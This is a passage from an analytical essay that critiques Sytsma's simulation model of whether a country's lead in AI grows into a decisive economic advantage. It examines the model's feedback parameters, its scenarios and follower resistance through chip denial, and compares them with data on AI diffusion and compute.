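| μ | How much a higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
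| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λ of −0.15 means a gap halves in under five years with nothing else affecting it. Sytsma based the range for λD on the spread of smartphones, which went from 10% to 50% of people in four years, and the range for λH on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centers. He had no data for β and ρ, so he used values from no effect to a very strong one.

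### Three ways for a lead to grow

The simplest way for a lead to grow is for the technology gap to widen faster the larger it is, which a positive λT represents. This might happen if the leader's AI did the research for its next AI. At λT = 0.1, the gap doubles every seven years, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen.

A lead can also grow when λT is negative, if deployment and technology feed each other, like a data flywheel for a whole economy. Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario sets β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and all three λs at −0.15. While hardware is plentiful, T gains 0.2 × D a year and loses 0.15 × T, so it grows if D is more than 0.75 times T. D gains 0.4 × T and loses 0.15 × D, so it grows if D is less than 2.67 times T. If the two gaps are about equal, both conditions hold and both gaps grow. Such a range exists whenever

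β × ρ > λT × λD

With these values, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is well above 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the lead grows.

The growth can stop if the leader's deployment gets further ahead than its hardware. H then takes the place of D in the equations for technology and income, and the lead can grow only if the leader's extra income buys enough hardware. In the stable gap scenario μ is 0.05, so H gains 0.05 × (T + H) a year and loses 0.15 × H. T still needs H to be more than 0.75 times T, but H now grows only while it is less than half of T. The two conditions cannot both hold, so the lead fades. For it to grow, the leader would need

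β × μ > λT × (λH + μ)

Here 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the lead fades, but very slowly. By these equations, the gaps eventually shrink by about 2% a year and would take about 30 years to halve. If μ were 0.065 instead of 0.05, the gaps would grow.

The table applies both conditions to Sytsma's four scenarios. In each cell, the number on the left must be larger for the lead to grow.

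| Scenario | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (AI stops improving much) | 0.005 against 0.0625: fades | 0.0005 against 0.06: fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.01 against 0.015: fades |
| Development flywheel (strong learning from use) | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |
| Intelligence explosion (λT = 0.1) | 0.01 against −0.01: grows | 0.015 against 0.005: grows |

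Neither condition includes the head start, which affects the initial size of the gaps but not whether they grow. Slow investment in other capital delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time and drawing values at random from the ranges above. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He classed a run as convergent if its values implied that the lead would eventually disappear, and counted separately the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To get that far ahead in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower. A leader that then invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend as much on it in one year as the follower earned in ten.

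About 20% of runs converged, and about half reached the hundredfold gap. A longer head start hardly changed the share that converged, as the conditions imply, but it made extreme gaps more common. When capital moved fast, 46% of runs with a 3-month head start reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a 24-month head start.

Self-feeding technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In 80 of the 82 runs that reached it without self-feeding technology, the leader did so by reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two relied on deployment and technology feeding each other, because a leader that deploys AI that fast usually runs short of hardware. According to Sytsma's summary for a general audience, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to reach the hundredfold gap was 10 years with self-feeding technology and 14.5 years without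 it.

### Early and late resistance

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, this time letting the follower resist once the leader's income was five times the follower's. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies, which slows both the leader's research and its use of AI. In "ecosystem containment", the follower and its allies keep the leader's AI out of their markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows the percentage of runs in which resistance kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

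| Follower's response | Self-feeding technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3 | 30 |
| Medium denial | 6 | 68 |
| Strong denial | 12 | 93 |
| Strong containment | 1 | 19 |

When strong denial failed against self-feeding technology, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. It worked about 25% of the time if the follower began early, while the income gap was still small.

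Sytsma concludes that the timing of resistance matters more than its strength, but his results only partly support this. Against self-feeding technology, starting early doubled the success of strong denial, but strengthening denial from weak to strong at the fivefold gap quadrupled its success. In the other runs, strong denial worked almost equally well at any of the earlier starting points.

The equations also set no size beyond which a lead becomes irreversible. The λs and the other feedback values stay the same however large the gap becomes, so a policy that makes a twofold lead fade would eventually make a fiftyfold lead fade too. Resistance that starts late fails more often in the simulations because the gap is already closer to a hundredfold and because the count stops at year 20. A real follower with a fiftieth of the leader's income might be too poor to resist, which would be a better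 reason to act early, but the model leaves that out.

Denial is also harder for a follower than it appears from the table, because it works only if the leader depends on the follower or its allies for something important. The American chip controls work the other way, with the leader restricting the follower.

### How far the results depend on the ranges

The range for λT matters most. Sytsma drew λT evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the runs had a positive value, which assumes self-feeding technology. Within his other ranges, a positive λT always makes the lead grow, whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. His choice of ranges therefore guaranteed in advance that these runs would diverge.

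He claims in his summary that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", because 40% to 60% of runs reached a hundredfold gap. But that share depends heavily on λT. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-feeding technology, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 without it, 82 (about 5%) did, and more than half converged. Someone who accepts all the other ranges but thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will feed itself in this way should expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time instead of half the time.

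The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma took it from the work of Eth and Davidson on AI that does AI research. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. He supposed that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader alone, that half of software progress counts towards general technology, and that a quarter of the extra progress stays out of the follower's reach:

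0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The result is how much the gap grows each year, so it belongs in the equation as φ, the leader's head start. Sytsma instead used it as λT, which multiplies the gap. Suppose the leader starts 28% ahead, a gap of 0.25. If the gap grows by 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is about 190 times as productive as the follower's after ten years. If λT is 0.5 instead, it is an absurd 10^16 or so times as productive.

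The difference matters most once the follower automates its own research. The calculation assumes that only the leader has done so. When the follower does too, the extra 0.5 a year disappears and the gap stops growing, as in the earlier example of a follower six months behind. With a positive λT, the gap instead keeps growing forever.

Denial's poor results depend on a similar choice. Strong denial lowers λT by 0.06, so λT becomes negative only if it started below 0.06. Only 12% of the positive draws were that low, and these were already the least likely to produce a hundredfold gap. In most of the other runs, denial could only slow the lead's growth. Chip restrictions would probably look much more effective if they could lower λT by 0.2, but Sytsma gives no evidence for either figure.

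Some of the runs classed as "diverging" also ended with small leads. About 28% of the runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, and in these the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. For comparison, Britain's industrial output per head was 1.45 times America's in 1900, but America was ahead by 1913.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma acknowledges that followers may catch up faster when they are far behind, because they have more to copy. If so, a growing gap would eventually level off, though at a large size. He also simplified by drawing each value independently, although in a world where technology spreads easily, its use probably does too.

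The model's test for scarce hardware can also be misleading. In the equations, hardware holds the leader back only if its lead in deployment is larger than its lead in hardware. American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, so by this test hardware would be scarce for the United States only if it used more than 16 times as much AI as China. Yet Anthropic has had more demand than its computing power could meet. If both economies are short of chips, what each can deploy depends on the chips it has, but the equations leave this out when the hardware lead is larger than the deployment lead.

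Sytsma's model also has only two economies. Forethought notes that the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if growth speeds up with size, the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which would be hard if American AI were directing work in German factories. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably manage this, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort. Sytsma's model includes all such efforts and their costs in the λs.

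Finally, a head start in the model ends within about two years, but a government can keep one going much longer. If restrictions on the follower added 0.3 to the hardware gap every year and λH were −0.15, the gap would settle at 2, where the leader has about seven times as much hardware. The lead would last as long as the restrictions did, even without feedback or growth.

### What the model can still show

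Despite these problems, the equations show that a lead could grow without self-improving AI if the other feedbacks were strong enough. They also separate a gap in models from a gap in income. According to Sytsma's summary, DeepSeek's efficient methods narrowed the gap in capability but not the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. A country could also gain an economic lead without the best models, and Sytsma thinks China might do so through its ability to build and deploy on a large scale.

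Both conditions multiply one feedback by another, so the loop fails if either feedback is too weak. If better technology does little to widen the use of AI, for example, it hardly matters how much companies learn from using it. One reliable measurement could therefore rule out a route to a growing lead, even if the other values stayed uncertain.

### Which values could be measured

μ is the easiest parameter to estimate. Sytsma matched its range to spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of national income. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at almost $1 trillion a year, which is about 1% of world output and would make μ about 0.01. The average draw in the simulation was five times that. With λT and λH both at −0.15 and μ at 0.01, reinvestment in hardware could make a lead grow only if β were above 2, twice the top of its range. American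 companies do most of this spending, so the figure for the United States alone is well above 1% of national income. If it were 3%, a β of just over 0.6 would be enough.

Data on who uses AI could help estimate λD, but the evidence so far is mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that Anthropic expects Claude use per person to level out between American states in 5 to 9 years, up from its earlier estimate of 2 to 5. Between countries, use is becoming less equal. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, rose from 45% to 48%. Countries are a better comparison for Sytsma's two economies than American states, which share a language, a government and a market.

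Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the richer countries of the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft's second-quarter figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. But Sytsma's gaps are based on ratios, and the ratio stayed at about 1.8. This steady ratio does not show that λD is zero, because better technology in the North could be widening the gap as fast as imitation closes it.

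The same data suggest that ρ may be low. The United States has the best models, but only 33.0% of its working-age people use AI, which puts it 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%. ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses* quotes Microsoft's conclusion that frontier capability "does not automatically produce broad diffusion". This will probably remain true while other countries can buy American models or download Chinese ones. However, Microsoft's measure, which is based on anonymized usage data, counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who directs a hundred agents. This matters because D depends on how much work the AI does. The measure also misses some newer services, and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* notes that adding them should raise China's figure in particular.

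Production figures show a growing hardware gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. On Sytsma's scale, that gap would grow by about 0.7 a year. The export controls cause much of this growth, so it does not mean that λH is positive.

The results depend most on β and λT, which are also the hardest values to measure. At the middle of Sytsma's range for β, an economy that deployed twice as much AI as its rival would gain a 41% advantage in technology every year from that alone. That seems too high, given that OpenAI had the most users and Anthropic still caught up with it. To measure β properly, researchers would need to know how much customers' use of a developer's models improves them.

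The best available evidence on λT is the gap between American and Chinese models. The Next Web (2026) reports that the best American models were 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points ahead on major benchmarks in May 2023. By March 2026, Anthropic's best model was only 39 points ahead of ByteDance's on Arena, which means people would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. This looks like a negative λT, but test scores have an upper limit and are a poor measure of how productive a model makes an economy. Most of the period also came before AI was doing much AI research, so the figures cannot show whether λT has since become positive.
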